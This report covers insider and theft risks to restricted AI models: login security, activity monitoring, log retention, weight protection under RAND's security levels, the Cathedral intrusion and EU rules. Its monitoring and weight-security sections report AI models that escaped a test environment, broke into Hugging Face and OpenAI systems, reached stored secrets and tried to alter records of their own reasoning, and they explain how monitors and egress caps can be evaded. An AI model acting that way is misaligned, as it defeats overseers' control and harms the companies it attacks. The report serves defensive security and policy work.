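| Approved device | Stops use from another machine | Makes access harder to lend or hand over |
| Short-lived token for one user | Cuts the theft short | Makes the culprit easier to identify |
| Approved network | Stops use from elsewhere | Keeps the activity where the employer can watch it |
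| Permitted model and project | Limits what the thief can reach | Limits what the insider can reach |
| Classifiers | Block requests outside the approved work | Block requests outside the approved work |

The three kinds of insider share a column because a login system cannot tell them apart. Each is the person the account belongs to.

### How well login methods work

The most useful public measurements of login methods are seven years old. *New research* (Thomas and Moscicki, 2019) describes a year-long study in which Google, New York University and the University of California, San Diego examined account hijacking. When Google detected a suspicious sign-in, such as one from a new device, it asked for extra proof of identity. The table shows the share of attacks that each kind of proof stopped.

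| Extra proof | Automated bots | Bulk phishing | Targeted attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code sent by text message | 100% | 96% | 76% |
| Prompt on the user's own device | 100% | 99% | 90% |
| Question, such as the last sign-in location | Effective | As low as 10% | Similarly weak |

Nobody who used only security keys fell for targeted phishing during the study. Google did not say how many people that was, so the result is less precise than it sounds.

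Some of the targeted attacks came from criminals who charged about $750 to break into an account and might keep trying for more than a month. They posed as relatives, colleagues or officials. Some built fake login pages that immediately tested the victim's password and then asked for the code sent by text message. Codes did worse than prompts because a person can type a code into the wrong website.

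A login method that blocks 90% of targeted attacks may be good enough for one person, but it protects a team poorly because the attacker needs only one account. Suppose each of 25 engineers at a partner firm faces one targeted attack, and the attacks succeed or fail independently. The chance that all 25 accounts stay protected is about 7% with device prompts (0.9^25) and 0.1% with text messages. A partner with a restricted model therefore needs a method that almost never fails.

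These figures cover ordinary Google accounts and predate phishing messages written by capable AI models. Google estimated that only one in a million of its users faced such targeted attacks, but an engineer with access to a restricted model is an obvious target. The ranking of the methods should still hold, because a hardware key, unlike a text message, ties each login to the real website's address.

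The US standards agency NIST now favours the same method. Its guidelines, revised in 2025, require phishing-resistant login at the highest level of assurance, with a private key that nobody can export. Passkeys use the same kind of paired numbers, but this requirement rules out many of them because a cloud account copies the private key between a person's phone and laptop.

From June 2026, OpenAI required individual members of Trusted Access for Cyber to use passkeys or security keys for its most permissive cyber models, according to its *Introducing Advanced Account Security* (2026). Since 1 September, the passkey has had to be hardware-backed, and members who do not comply return to the standard level of access, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. The FIDO Alliance, which develops the passkey standard, argues in *OpenAI will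 gate its most capable cyber models* that a credential nobody can phish, copy or synchronise makes accounts much harder to hijack and resell. A thief can still copy the session token issued after login, so OpenAI has also shortened sessions, and it alerts users when somebody logs in.

A thief without the key may pose as its owner and claim to have lost it. OpenAI has blocked this method by disabling account recovery through email or text message, and its support staff cannot restore an account. As a result, an owner who loses every key and backup is also locked out. The risk of locking out real users is partly why Google did not demand extra proof at every sign-in. In one experiment, 38% of users did not have their phone with them when Google asked for it. Security professionals, however, can reasonably be expected to keep a spare key.

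Instead of enrolling their staff, organisations may take the easier option of attesting that their own single sign-on is phishing-resistant. OpenAI then relies on the partner's word, as it does with background checks. It could ask for better evidence, because many single sign-on systems can report which method somebody used for each login.

A strong login also offers little protection if the software behind it has a flaw. OpenAI protects its staff with hardware keys, as the FIDO Alliance notes. On 25 July 2026, researchers at the security firm Hacktron combined two critical flaws to compromise several OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts, according to Slashdot's *Gemini Breached Three Outside Systems, and Claude-Using Researchers Breached OpenAI* (2026). They used Claude and needed less than 72 hours, according to CBS News' *AI security experts say they used Claude to hack ChatGPT* (2026).

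### Watching what happens after login

Once Dana is logged in, the developer can record what she does, look for unusual activity, have a person review it and cut off her access. OpenAI's April 2026 plan, *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age*, describes this kind of monitoring. OpenAI analyses activity afterwards and compares it with intelligence about known attackers, partly to find accounts that someone has taken over. If the risk rises, OpenAI can block more requests, reduce quotas, make users log in again, move them to a lower tier or remove their access.

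Making somebody log in again is the least disruptive response. It stops a thief with a copied token and delays a legitimate user by only a few seconds, so the service can do it automatically on weak evidence. It doesn't stop a hostile insider, who can touch the security key again. A lower quota slows down anyone collecting answers to train a rival model. Removing access works against everybody, but a mistake could lock out the people defending a hospital or a bank in the middle of an attack. A person should normally review the evidence first, unless a few more minutes of access would be dangerous.

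Alerts work best against thieves, because they rarely behave like the people they steal from. Tom might log in from another city, work at night and ask about hospital software. A malicious Dana would work from her usual desk at her usual hours, on subjects close to her job. If somebody coerced her, her requests might suddenly change, but they would also change if her manager gave her a new project. A planted agent is even harder to detect this way, because he has been hostile since his first day and the system has no earlier honest use to compare with.

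Sensitive alerts also create a lot of work. Suppose 5,000 approved users each have ten sessions a day, and the system wrongly flags 1% of those sessions, or 500 a day. At 20 minutes each, these false alerts would occupy about 21 full-time reviewers. If the system flagged only 0.1% of innocent sessions, two or three reviewers would be enough, but a less sensitive system would probably miss more real misuse.

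An AI model can do the first reading of the logs, as one did when Anthropic searched its contractors' transcripts. But Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, called the AI tools used in one investigation "super, super unreliable", according to Gioino (2026), in *'We can't trust them completely'*. The investigators were examining the records of OpenAI models that had escaped a test environment in July and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Chan's colleague Sam Manning said the models had been trying to cover their tracks and change the records of their own reasoning. An ordinary user's conversations are probably easier to review than those records, but the incident is a good reason to store logs where neither the user nor the model can alter them.

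Revocation has to cover every credential a person can use. If the bank disables Dana's company login, she can't start a new session, but an API key she created last month may still work. Some systems check only a token's signature and expiry time, so a cancelled token with 50 minutes left keeps working until it expires. Developers and partners should rehearse a revocation, then try every old credential to see whether any still works.

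### Customers who want no records

Many customers who legitimately need a restricted model also have good reason not to let the developer store their conversations. Dana's may contain the bank's source code and a precise description of an unfixed flaw. If a developer stored such conversations for hundreds of partners, its records would be a valuable target for theft because they would contain ways to break into banks, power companies and hospitals.

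A customer that wants both trusted access and zero data retention has to discuss it with OpenAI. OpenAI promises in its April plan to preserve privacy "where appropriate" while still detecting misuse, which leaves it wide discretion in each case. Anthropic plans to resolve the conflict between privacy and misuse detection with its 30-day retention rule.

There are several possible compromises, and they catch different people.

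| What the developer keeps | What it can still catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, though classifiers still run | A single request that is plainly dangerous | Harmless-looking requests that add up over several weeks |
| Times, locations and volumes, without the text | Many stolen credentials; mass copying of answers | An insider who asks forbidden questions at her usual desk |
| Only the conversations that classifiers flag | Misuse that the classifiers recognise | Anything they fail to flag |
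| Nothing, but the customer keeps full logs | Misuse by staff at an honest partner | A front company, or an insider who controls the logs |
| Everything, encrypted, for a fixed period | Patterns across weeks; later investigation of an insider | Misuse that comes to light after the period ends |

For restricted models, keeping all records, including the text of requests, for a fixed period seems the right default. Insiders are the hardest people to catch without that text, and a customer that cannot accept having its records stored can use the public model instead. The developer can reduce the risk from theft by encrypting each customer's records separately and requiring two people to approve opening them.

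Thirty days is short for this purpose. Google found Linwei Ding's first upload more than 19 months after he made it. A 30-day limit would have left Anthropic only about the last month to search when it went back to look for misuse during the eleven months without biological filters. A longer limit would help investigators but give a thief more to steal. Developers could perhaps keep the text for a few months and keep the record of who connected, when and from where for a few years.

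### Staff who use models with the safeguards off

A developer can make the same six checks on its own employees, but it sometimes turns off the classifiers for them, often for safety testing. Gioino reports that OpenAI said it had "intentionally not enabled" its safeguards in the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in, and that its monitoring failed to flag what the models were doing. Anthropic said its Claude models hacked three companies during tests while running without the public versions' monitoring and classifiers.

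Models, not hostile employees, caused these incidents, but an employee who wanted help with an attack in the same environment would presumably have encountered no classifier either, and perhaps triggered no alert. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI later tested the safeguards on its public products and concluded that they would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in had they been left on in that environment.

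OpenAI has since accepted, in *Path to Astra* (2026), that a model as capable as GPT-6 Astra requires stronger safeguards during development as well as before release. The company describes the model as able to find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. If a test needs the classifiers off, the other checks have to be stricter. The developer can name the few people who may take part, give them separate machines with no route to the internet, log everything, and end their access when the test is over.

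Outsiders know little about how far developers do this. In its April plan, OpenAI says it is strengthening need-to-know access, the detection of unusual behaviour and the records that investigators would use. It does not say how many employees can use a model without safeguards. In a passage from its February risk report that Delaney and colleagues quote, Anthropic says that sophisticated insiders "remain out of scope for ASL-3", the safety standard it was then applying. Defending against them would take more investment in security than the company had made so far. These insiders include people who work with a foreign intelligence service, so at that time Anthropic did not claim it could stop a planted agent.

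Delaney and colleagues want developers to report roughly how many employees and contractors can query a model, how many can train it further, and how many can access its weights, including the weights of retired models that are still dangerous. They also ask how many people can use versions with reduced safeguards. These numbers would help a regulator judge how likely each group is to include somebody hostile.

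They also ask whether developers log every internal conversation, whether anyone looks for unusual patterns, and whether the models refuse plainly harmful requests from authorised staff. Another question is whether developers hire attackers to play an insider helped by a foreign state. Such a test would show much more than a written policy, which does not reveal whether a control is running.

Most of this would go confidentially to regulators, since a detailed account of the defences could help a malicious insider avoid them. That is a sensible reason to withhold alert thresholds and test results, but a less convincing one for withholding the number of people with access. A spy gains little from learning that 40 people can use an unfiltered model, and publishing the figure would let the public see whether it was growing.

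Chan went further in September, telling reporters that internal models often have not been through much safety testing. He said of the companies that "we can't trust them completely to tell us about the safety of models". He also called missing safeguards "potentially a factor" in recent incidents, but did not point to a particular one. He is hardly hostile to the industry, having just written a paper with OpenAI's chief scientist and an Anthropic co-founder. The two companies' own accounts of their tests support his narrower point that they have run powerful models internally with safeguards off.

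### Cathedral's intrusion at Anthropic

In October 2026 the security start-up Cathedral disclosed that its AI agents had got into some of Anthropic's business systems through software made by other companies. Cathedral, founded by former members of the US government's Department of Government Efficiency, was working under a programme in which Anthropic pays researchers who find flaws. Most of what is public comes from a draft of Cathedral's report that The Washington Post reviewed.

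Cathedral says its agents took less than 12 hours to find ways to reach meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and internal messages (Yildirim, 2026, *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic*). It called the result a "wake-up call for every company in America" because weaknesses in ordinary business software had exposed one of the most advanced companies. It says it accessed as little data as possible.

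Anthropic confirms that the researchers entered a limited set of sales, personnel and IT systems. They reached business contact details for some customers and partners, and some basic user account records. Anthropic says they did not reach source code, model weights or users' conversations with Claude, and that they had already tried for several days to break into its own software and failed. Its monitoring detected part of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and Anthropic blocked the access the same day, according to Crónica Viva's *EEUU* (2026). The company has found no sign that anyone else used these flaws.

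The two firms disagree about how significant the intrusion was and how Cathedral behaved. Anthropic accuses Cathedral of exaggerating the danger to national security and of breaking the programme's rules by not disclosing everything it had done. Both firms have reasons to describe events in their own favour. Cathedral sells protection against attacks like this one, and one of its founders was reportedly involved in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. Anthropic was about to list its shares.

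Alex Stamos, security chief at the AI coding company Cognition, reviewed the report at the Post's invitation. He thought the researchers had found a significant problem and that Anthropic could have managed its outside software better, though he called the risk common and difficult, according to 凤凰网科技's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026). Anthropic disabled the affected software until its suppliers confirmed they had fixed it.

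On the public evidence, the separation between Anthropic's business systems and its models held. The data was still valuable because salaries and job offers could help a foreign intelligence service decide whom to bribe, and a meeting transcript could contain algorithmic insights.

The case also shows a gap in checks designed for people. A sales or personnel program connected to a company's data usually has its own credential, which works at any hour without anyone touching a hardware key. A developer therefore has to treat each connected program as another user, with a named owner, narrow permissions, an expiry date and its own alerts. A breach can also begin at a supplier's own supplier. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* traces the unauthorised use of Mythos to a breach at the data firm Mercor, and that breach to an earlier one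 at LiteLLM, a software supplier.

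## Protecting the weights when one trusted person turns

Cathedral's agents did not reach Anthropic's model weights, but some Anthropic staff have to work with the weights. An engineer who moves a model to a new data centre or trains it further may be able to copy it. A developer can limit how much any one of these people could take, even if it has badly misjudged that person.

### Fewer copies and fewer people

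Every copy of the weights needs its own guards, logs and access rules, so the simplest measure is to keep few copies. RAND warns that a thief can still steal a well-protected model if a less secure copy exists elsewhere. At SL3, the level meant to stop insiders, it wants developers to keep weights in a few centrally managed places, on machines that aren't also used for less secure work, and to prevent researchers from making copies. Limiting copies gets harder as a model becomes popular, because the developer may need them in many data centres to serve its customers.

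RAND also suggests limiting how many people have each kind of access. At SL3, up to 100 could run their own code on the weights through a channel with limited output, 50 could work on the weights directly in an isolated room, and 20 could make copies. Suppose, as before, that one person in 10,000 is hostile. If 2,000 people can copy a model, the chance that at least one of them is hostile is 18%. With 20 people it is 0.2%, although a state that learned their names would concentrate on them.

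Some experts RAND interviewed insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary, unworkable or unjustified. RAND argues that narrower interfaces to the weights can ease much of this conflict.

### Interfaces that keep the weights on the server

An ordinary customer sends text to a model and gets text back. RAND wants most staff to work through similarly narrow interfaces, which keep the weights on the server and return only a result. For example, a researcher who wants to train the model further could use two functions. One runs the model on her data and returns the output of its last layer, and the other takes her corrections to that output and works backwards through the model.

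An interface can leak a model's weights even if each request looks harmless. A function that returns a single weight reveals almost nothing when used once, but someone who runs it for every weight has copied the model. RAND also warns against letting engineers score the model with any formula they like, because they could write formulas whose scores reveal the weights. Even a public interface can leak some information about the weights. RAND cites a 2024 paper in which Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered part of a commercial model's weights by sending it queries.

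Restricting access to the weights also hinders honest researchers, because popular tools for debugging a model or studying what happens inside it need full access to them. For this work, RAND proposes an isolated room where researchers can run any code they want on computers with no outside connection, and nobody may carry electronics in or out. Someone could still copy weights onto paper, but a one-terabyte model with two bytes per weight has 500 billion of them, which would take about 16,000 years to write down at one per second. A memory card the size of a fingernail can hold them all, so the room protects the weights only if searches at the door catch such devices.

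### Limits on outgoing data

An egress limit caps how much data can leave a protected network in a given time. It works because the weights are far larger than a typical answer. Sending out one terabyte takes about 2.2 hours over a connection that carries 1 gigabit a second, but 200 days under a cap of 5 gigabytes a day.

A thief may not need the whole terabyte. RAND notes that a model still works decently if each weight is rounded to 4 bits. Many large models also consist of specialised parts that do not all run at once, so a quarter of the weights might be dangerous on their own. The table applies this to an illustrative one-terabyte model that stores each weight in 16 bits. Its last column uses RAND's suggested SL4 cap of 5% of the size of the weights per year.

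| What the thief takes | Size | At 1 gigabit a second | At 5 gigabytes a day | At 5% of the weights a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole model | 1,000 GB | 2.2 hours | 200 days | 20 years |
| A 4-bit copy | 250 GB | 33 minutes | 50 days | 5 years |
| A quarter of the 4-bit copy | 62.5 GB | 8 minutes | 12.5 days | 15 months |

In hacking ability, a restricted model stays about half a year ahead of freely available ones, so a thief gains little from a theft that takes 200 days but nearly the whole lead from one that takes 12. RAND advises developers to set caps as if the weights were at most a tenth of their actual size.

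A cap also gives the developer time to notice the theft, but that time helps only if someone is monitoring for it. Google took more than 19 months to find Linwei Ding's first upload. In that time, a thief limited to 5 gigabytes a day could have taken the whole terabyte almost three times.

At SL4, RAND recommends using hardware to enforce the cap on outgoing data, for example a cable that cannot carry more, because an administrator can change a software setting. The cap has to cover all connections together, or a thief could split the weights among them. A cap doesn't stop someone from carrying the weights out on a disk, so RAND also recommends sealing USB ports and banning personal devices near the machines.

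RAND's experts argued heatedly about egress limits. Some thought them extremely useful and nearly painless, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate work. Who is right probably depends on how many people use the model. Suppose 5,000 approved users each receive 100,000 tokens of output a day, at about four bytes a token. Their total of 2 gigabytes a day fits under the 5-gigabyte cap. RAND's SL4 cap would allow the one-terabyte model only about 0.14 gigabytes a day, enough for about 340 of those users. A public chatbot with millions of users would far exceed either cap. Restricted models are therefore easier to protect with egress limits than public ones, though a large partner programme would still need a fairly loose cap.

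### Two approvers

A developer sometimes needs to copy all the weights, for instance to open a new data centre. RAND wants several people to approve each full copy, including a senior executive such as the head of security. It also wants at least two people to approve changes to sensitive code, since an engineer who can rewrite the interface can remove its limits.

The nuclear two-person rule puts two people in the same room, but a computer system can enforce a similar rule with cryptography. It can split the key that decrypts the weights into a random number and the difference between that number and the key. With suitable arithmetic, neither number alone reveals anything about the key. Two approvers each hold one of the numbers, so both are needed to decrypt the weights.

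Suppose, for illustration, that each of two approvers has a 1% chance of being compromised, whether through malice, coercion or a hacked laptop. If these risks are independent, the chance that both are compromised is 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.01%. But if the second is compromised 20% of the time when the first is, the chance is 0.01 × 0.20, or 0.2%. Adding the second approver then makes theft only 5 times less likely, instead of 100 times.

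We can expect this kind of link because the same malware can infect both laptops, and a spy who has recruited one engineer can ask her which colleague might also need money. An insider is even more likely to find help if she can choose her approver. Suppose she is one of 20 people who can approve copies, and each of the other 19 has an independent 1% chance of being compromised. There is then a 17% chance that at least one of them would help her. The system should therefore pick the second approver, preferably from another team.

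The second person may also be honest but careless. If he approves half of all requests without reading them, a hostile colleague gets through at least half the time. RAND's SL4 adds a wait of at least 24 hours before changes to the interface code take effect, so that others can see and block them. The wait also stops an attacker who controls several laptops from proposing and approving a change overnight. None of this helps if an engineer can bypass the process by using an emergency override or opening the files directly, and RAND calls closing these routes critical.

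### Confidential computing

A data-centre administrator may be able to steal weights without anyone's approval, because an ordinary server holds them unencrypted in memory while the model runs, and an administrator can read that memory. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this.

When the chip starts, it calculates a fingerprint of the software it has loaded, which changes if anybody alters the software. The chip signs the fingerprint with a secret key that the manufacturer built in. The developer's system checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with a list of approved software. If both checks pass, it sends the weights, encrypted so that only that chip can read them. The chip decrypts them internally and returns only the model's answer. If an administrator loads different software, the fingerprint won't match the list and the system won't send the weights.

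This moves the trust to whoever approves the software. An insider who gets approval for a program that outputs the weights can use the chip to steal them, so changes to the approved list also need two approvers. An attacker may also be able to leak the weights by running a sequence of small approved operations that are each safe alone.

Physical attacks are the other weakness. RAND wrote in 2024 that confidential computing on AI chips did not protect against them, and *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) reports that chipmakers still exclude them from the threats their products cover. In October 2025, academic researchers demonstrated TEE.fail, an attack in which a device costing under $1,000 read a server's memory traffic and extracted secret keys from Intel's and AMD's systems. A technician working beside the server would have the access such an attack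 needs. Even so, RAND's experts agreed overwhelmingly that confidential computing was an important next step, because it shuts out the much larger number of people who can reach a server only through software.

### What RAND asks for at each level

RAND's levels are cumulative, and each requires more independent layers of defence than the one below it. A layer counts as independent if the experts believe it would hold even if every other layer failed.

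| | SL3 | SL4 | SL5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage | A few central copies on dedicated machines | Physically separate machines, with hardware caps on all output | A completely isolated network, except for models in production use |
| Access | Narrow interfaces; limits of 100, 50 and 20 people | No person or pair can reach the machines without further approval | Supervision for everyone |
| Technology | Two approvers for sensitive code | Confidential computing; single-purpose hardware for outside connections | Mathematical checks of key hardware; suppliers of extreme reliability |
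| Staff | Screening every six months for people with access | Occasional integrity tests; vetting of investors | Personal protection for executives and people who handle sensitive material |
| Independent layers | 2 | 4 | 8 |

SL3 resembles what a careful bank might do, though RAND also calls for a security team of at least two dozen people or 5% of the staff, whichever is larger. RAND recommends paying outside testers to try to steal the weights using an employee's credentials. SL4 would probably rule out standard cloud services, since the developer needs at least a separate room for its own machines.

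RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible". A model that serves customers has to connect to the outside world, and nobody had built the specialised hardware to do that safely enough. RAND thought companies would probably need help from the national security community to reach SL5.

### The 2026 SL5 Standard

Thiergart and colleagues try to turn RAND's highest level into a specification. Their preliminary draft, dated March 2026, comes from the task force that Thiergart co-leads. They thank OpenAI's head of security and Anthropic's deputy head of security, who do not necessarily endorse the draft. They assume an attack comparable to one by 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, working for years with up to $1 billion. They concentrate on measures that a developer has to start preparing years in advance.

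The developer would build a network with no outside connections and keep the most sensitive models inside it in "weight enclaves", each housed in a single building. Only tested and signed code could run in an enclave, so researchers could not type in commands as they work. They could experiment more freely on the rest of the isolated network, where a model could answer requests but hardware would limit how much data leaves the enclave. Staff would have to move anything over that limit on encrypted drives.

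That last rule could severely limit developers who want to train one model across several sites, because the sites need to exchange huge amounts of data during training. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that the sites might swap drives once a day for some kinds of training, but they acknowledge that this is speculative and that distributed training may turn out to be infeasible.

The draft sorts staff into five sensitivity levels. Only people at the top level could enter the secure area unescorted, and two of them would always have to be present. Everyone else, including equipment vendors, would need a continuous escort. The company would rescreen people at the top level every 13 months, with intensive monitoring in between. That is oddly less often than the six months RAND suggests at SL3. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private vetting is good enough against such an attacker and list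 government involvement as an open question.

The buildings would have interlocking doors, no wireless devices and, wherever safety codes allow, no windows. Computers give off faint radio signals that an eavesdropper may decode, so the racks holding the weights would need shielding that cuts those signals by 100 decibels, or a factor of 10 billion in power. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* finds that existing standards rarely require enough of this protection outside classified sites.

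Changes to chips may take the longest. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, memory isolation depends partly on a protected area in the server's main processor, whereas the draft calls for an AI chip that protects itself even if an attacker controls the rest of the machine. A chip maker has to add such features before it finalises the design, so developers need to request them years ahead.

The task force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to activate it within six months of deciding to. It does not estimate the cost. A developer would have to pay for new buildings, custom hardware and a large vetting operation, and then accept slower daily work.

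A network with no outside connections also cannot serve a restricted model to partners over the internet. The draft is mainly intended for a developer whose most valuable model does AI research inside the company. Anthropic could protect a model like that at SL5, but it could not protect Mythos 5 at that level while 200 outside organisations were using it.

### What developers say about their own security

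Anthropic has been fairly open about which insiders its security does not cover. In May 2025 it introduced its ASL-3 standard, which is separate from RAND's SL3, and announced two-person authorisation for access to weights along with early egress limits. The policy covered "basic" insiders but not sophisticated ones, whom it defined as people with lasting access to the systems that process the weights, or the ability to request temporary access. The standard therefore did not cover theft by the trusted engineers who could most easily steal a model, or by states that specifically targeted the company. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report still left sophisticated insiders out of scope.

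An egress limit still slows those engineers down, even if Anthropic does not promise to stop them. But a partner or regulator who read only the standard's name could easily assume that it covered those engineers too.

Google DeepMind's 2025 safety framework used RAND's scale to recommend roughly SL2 for models that could greatly help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and SL3 or SL4 for models that could accelerate or automate AI research. Because SL2 does not cover insider threats, a developer could have met that recommendation for a model restricted for its hacking skills with no special defence against a hostile employee. OpenAI's 2025 framework listed general measures, such as least privilege and outside audits, without giving a RAND level.

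These statements describe plans and promises more than test results, and none is recent enough to show how well the companies protect their current models. Thiergart guessed in 2025 that a few very advanced developers might have begun some SL4 measures. The task force's target of 2028 or 2029 suggests that none of them is close to reaching SL5.

### Whether anyone has stolen a leading model

The International AI Safety Report, a review by experts from many countries, found no confirmed theft of a leading model's weights up to December 2025. None of the 2026 incidents described so far was a confirmed theft of weights either. The contractors with Anthropic's API key took no weights, Cathedral did not reach any, and OpenAI found no proof that its arrested engineer had taken source code.

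The most worrying insider case in 2026 involved AI models rather than a person. Hugging Face announced July's break-in days before OpenAI revealed that its own models were responsible, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #78*. The models ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers. International Business Times' *OpenAI's Models Were Already Breaking Rules* (2026) reports that they also broke into OpenAI's own systems and reached hundreds of stored secrets. Such secrets are typically passwords and keys, which could let an intruder reach better-protected systems.

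Thiergart and colleagues treat a model that tries to copy itself out as an insider threat. Many of the same defences apply, since an egress limit slows an AI agent as much as it slows an engineer. Their draft does not yet include measures specific to this threat.

The two earlier leaks that RAND mentions are a better guide to what a trusted person can do. Meta gave the weights of its first Llama model to approved researchers in 2023, and within about a week somebody had posted them online. In 2024 the head of the French developer Mistral blamed an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access for leaking one of its models. The leaked copy had been compressed by rounding each weight to fewer bits. In both cases the developer had handed over the weights themselves, so it could not rely on an egress limit or a second approver to prevent the leak.

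A lack of confirmed thefts is only moderately reassuring, because copying a file leaves the original in place and a state that has stolen a model has good reason to keep quiet. If Anthropic is right that Chinese companies copied Claude's answers on a large scale, that is mild evidence that they didn't have the weights, since they would have had less reason to copy the answers if they did.

### Why algorithmic insights are harder to protect

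Ding took designs and know-how from Google, not weights, and the measures above would have done little to stop him. Algorithmic insights can take up very little data. If a new training technique fits in a one-kilobyte note, sending it would use one five-millionth of the 5-gigabyte daily cap.

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a separate RAND study published on 20 July 2026 (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), identifies 44 ways to steal an insight, compared with 38 in the earlier report on weights. The bigger difference is where the secrets are. One training method may exist in code, in an internal document and in its inventors' heads, so a thief can copy the code, steal the document or get an inventor to talk. Outsiders can sometimes work out parts of the method from the model's behaviour.

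The study's 20 experts rated approaches that work through people as highly feasible for attackers at every level, including amateurs. A researcher may accidentally reveal something at a conference. Participants said that even an idea as important as the attention mechanism, on which today's language models rely, could leak through an overheard phone call.

Better algorithms halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. A rival who learned a year's worth of secret improvements could therefore do roughly three times as much with the same computers. He could also use those improvements in every later model, whereas stolen weights would give him only one model. But he needs computers, data and skilled engineers to benefit, and another company may discover the same technique independently within weeks. The weights would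 be much more useful to a criminal who wants help with an immediate attack.

The main defence is compartmentalisation, in which each person learns only the parts of a secret that their work requires. If 200 researchers all know the whole of a four-part training method, any one of them can reveal all of it. Splitting them into four teams that each know one part limits a hostile researcher to revealing that part. But somebody still has to put the parts together, and researchers often get ideas from work outside their own project. OpenAI's shared code repository made it easy to get ideas this way, which is also why some of its staff complained about it.

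Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define five security levels for insights, matched to the same five grades of attacker. The developer first needs suitable protection for the weights, because they can reveal some of the techniques used to produce them. Levels 1 and 2 mostly extend normal company security and need-to-know rules. Level 3 adds formal classification of secrets, an insider-risk programme and separated networks. Levels 4 and 5 could require isolated facilities, government-style vetting, and restrictions on remote work, travel and communication.

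Those restrictions affect far more of the working day than a locked room for weights does, because an engineer can do most of her job without touching the weights but can hardly do research without discussing ideas. The study leaves companies to decide which insights to protect this way. Most techniques surely don't warrant it, since a secret that rivals will find in a month cannot justify years of construction.

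### Whether a company can keep out a top state

RAND's experts disagreed most about the highest levels. At the extremes, some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, and others thought no system could ever seriously hinder a top-priority operation by one of the most capable states.

History supports the pessimists. States collect software flaws that nobody else knows about, tamper with equipment before delivery, and recruit people. Isolation does not always stop them. RAND cites reporting that a mole working for Dutch intelligence helped get Stuxnet, malware that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, into an isolated nuclear site. However, those attackers mainly needed to get a small program in, while someone stealing weights has to get hundreds of gigabytes out. A physical cap on how fast data can leave makes that slow, even for an attacker who controls every computer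 inside.

RAND judged in 2024 that standard industry methods could not defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state, but that new technology might plausibly protect an isolated one. Nobody can test that claim properly, because a company that has detected no theft cannot tell whether it stopped the spies or missed them. The draft standard would let a company's own security chief certify its buildings, and Thiergart and colleagues themselves question how much assurance that gives.

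Security below SL5 is still useful against states. If a developer can stop a state's standard operations, the state has to use one of its few top-priority operations instead, and it might prefer to use that one elsewhere.

Companies also worry that this level of security would slow their research too much. Suppose a developer is six months ahead of its rivals and SL5 would slow its research by 20%. It would lose 2.4 months of progress a year. If a theft would erase its whole lead, the security is worthwhile only if it cuts the yearly chance of theft by at least 40 percentage points. These numbers are illustrative, but faced with a trade-off like this, a company that considers only its commercial lead might reasonably refuse to adopt SL5.

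The calculation leaves out people outside the company, who would suffer most of the harm if thieves used the model to attack hospitals or to help make a biological weapon. That is a good reason for governments to share the expense. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort to reach SL5. NIST has published a draft on protecting AI data centres, according to *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026).

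The worry about speed is a much weaker objection to SL3. Keeping few copies, blocking direct access to the weights and requiring a second approver all cause some delay, but most researchers could work much as before. Developers whose models are dangerous enough to restrict have little excuse for not already taking these measures.

For SL5, the task force proposes, as a compromise, that developers prepare the buildings and chips now and accept the daily restrictions only when a model is dangerous enough to need them. This would avoid years of unnecessary delay, but the switch is planned to take six months, about as long as a restricted model keeps its lead in hacking. A developer would therefore have to decide to switch before it finished training the model, when it could only guess how dangerous the model would be.

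## What laws and outside inspectors require

Neither EU nor Californian law requires developers to reach a particular RAND security level. The EU is the most specific about how developers should guard against their own staff. California requires them to publish a plan and follow it. The federal measures that President Trump introduced in June and September 2026 are voluntary.

### The EU's Code of Practice

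The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to protect them with adequate cybersecurity, but does not define "adequate". The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a Code of Practice published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the Code that year, while Meta refused.

Developers that sign must state which attackers they intend to stop. These must include insiders, a category that covers senior managers, disgruntled employees, industrial spies who have infiltrated the company, and AI models that copy themselves out of its systems. Developers must also plan for outside criminals comparable to ten professionals working for several months with up to €1 million. States are covered only if they count as "other expected threat actors", although a leading developer could hardly argue that no state wants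 its model.

Under the Code's measures on staff, developers run background checks on employees and contractors who have, or might reasonably obtain, access to unreleased weights or to the systems that control that access. They also train staff to recognise and report insider threats, and periodically test staff integrity. The Code does not specify what a background check must cover or how often to repeat it.

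The technical measures are more detailed. A developer keeps a register of every device that holds the weights, sets an alert for copying to unmanaged devices, and encrypts the weights in storage and in transit. It reviews who has access at least every six months. It also limits how fast data can leave through interfaces to the weights, and how many people can bypass those interfaces. Confidential computing is required only "as appropriate".

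The background checks protect the model's weights but not access to its answers. Anthropic's data-labelling contractors could query its models without biological filters but had no access to the weights, so the rule would not have required checks on them. The Code mentions limiting API access to vetted users only as an example of a safety measure and sets no standard for the vetting. A developer would still have to show that the overall risk was acceptable.

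The security duty does not apply to a model that is less capable than one anyone can download. For hacking, the exemption might therefore begin after about half a year, when there is little left to protect. The exemption fits biology less well, because a model could fall behind in general ability and still give better help with pathogens. The wording does not make clear how to compare two such models.

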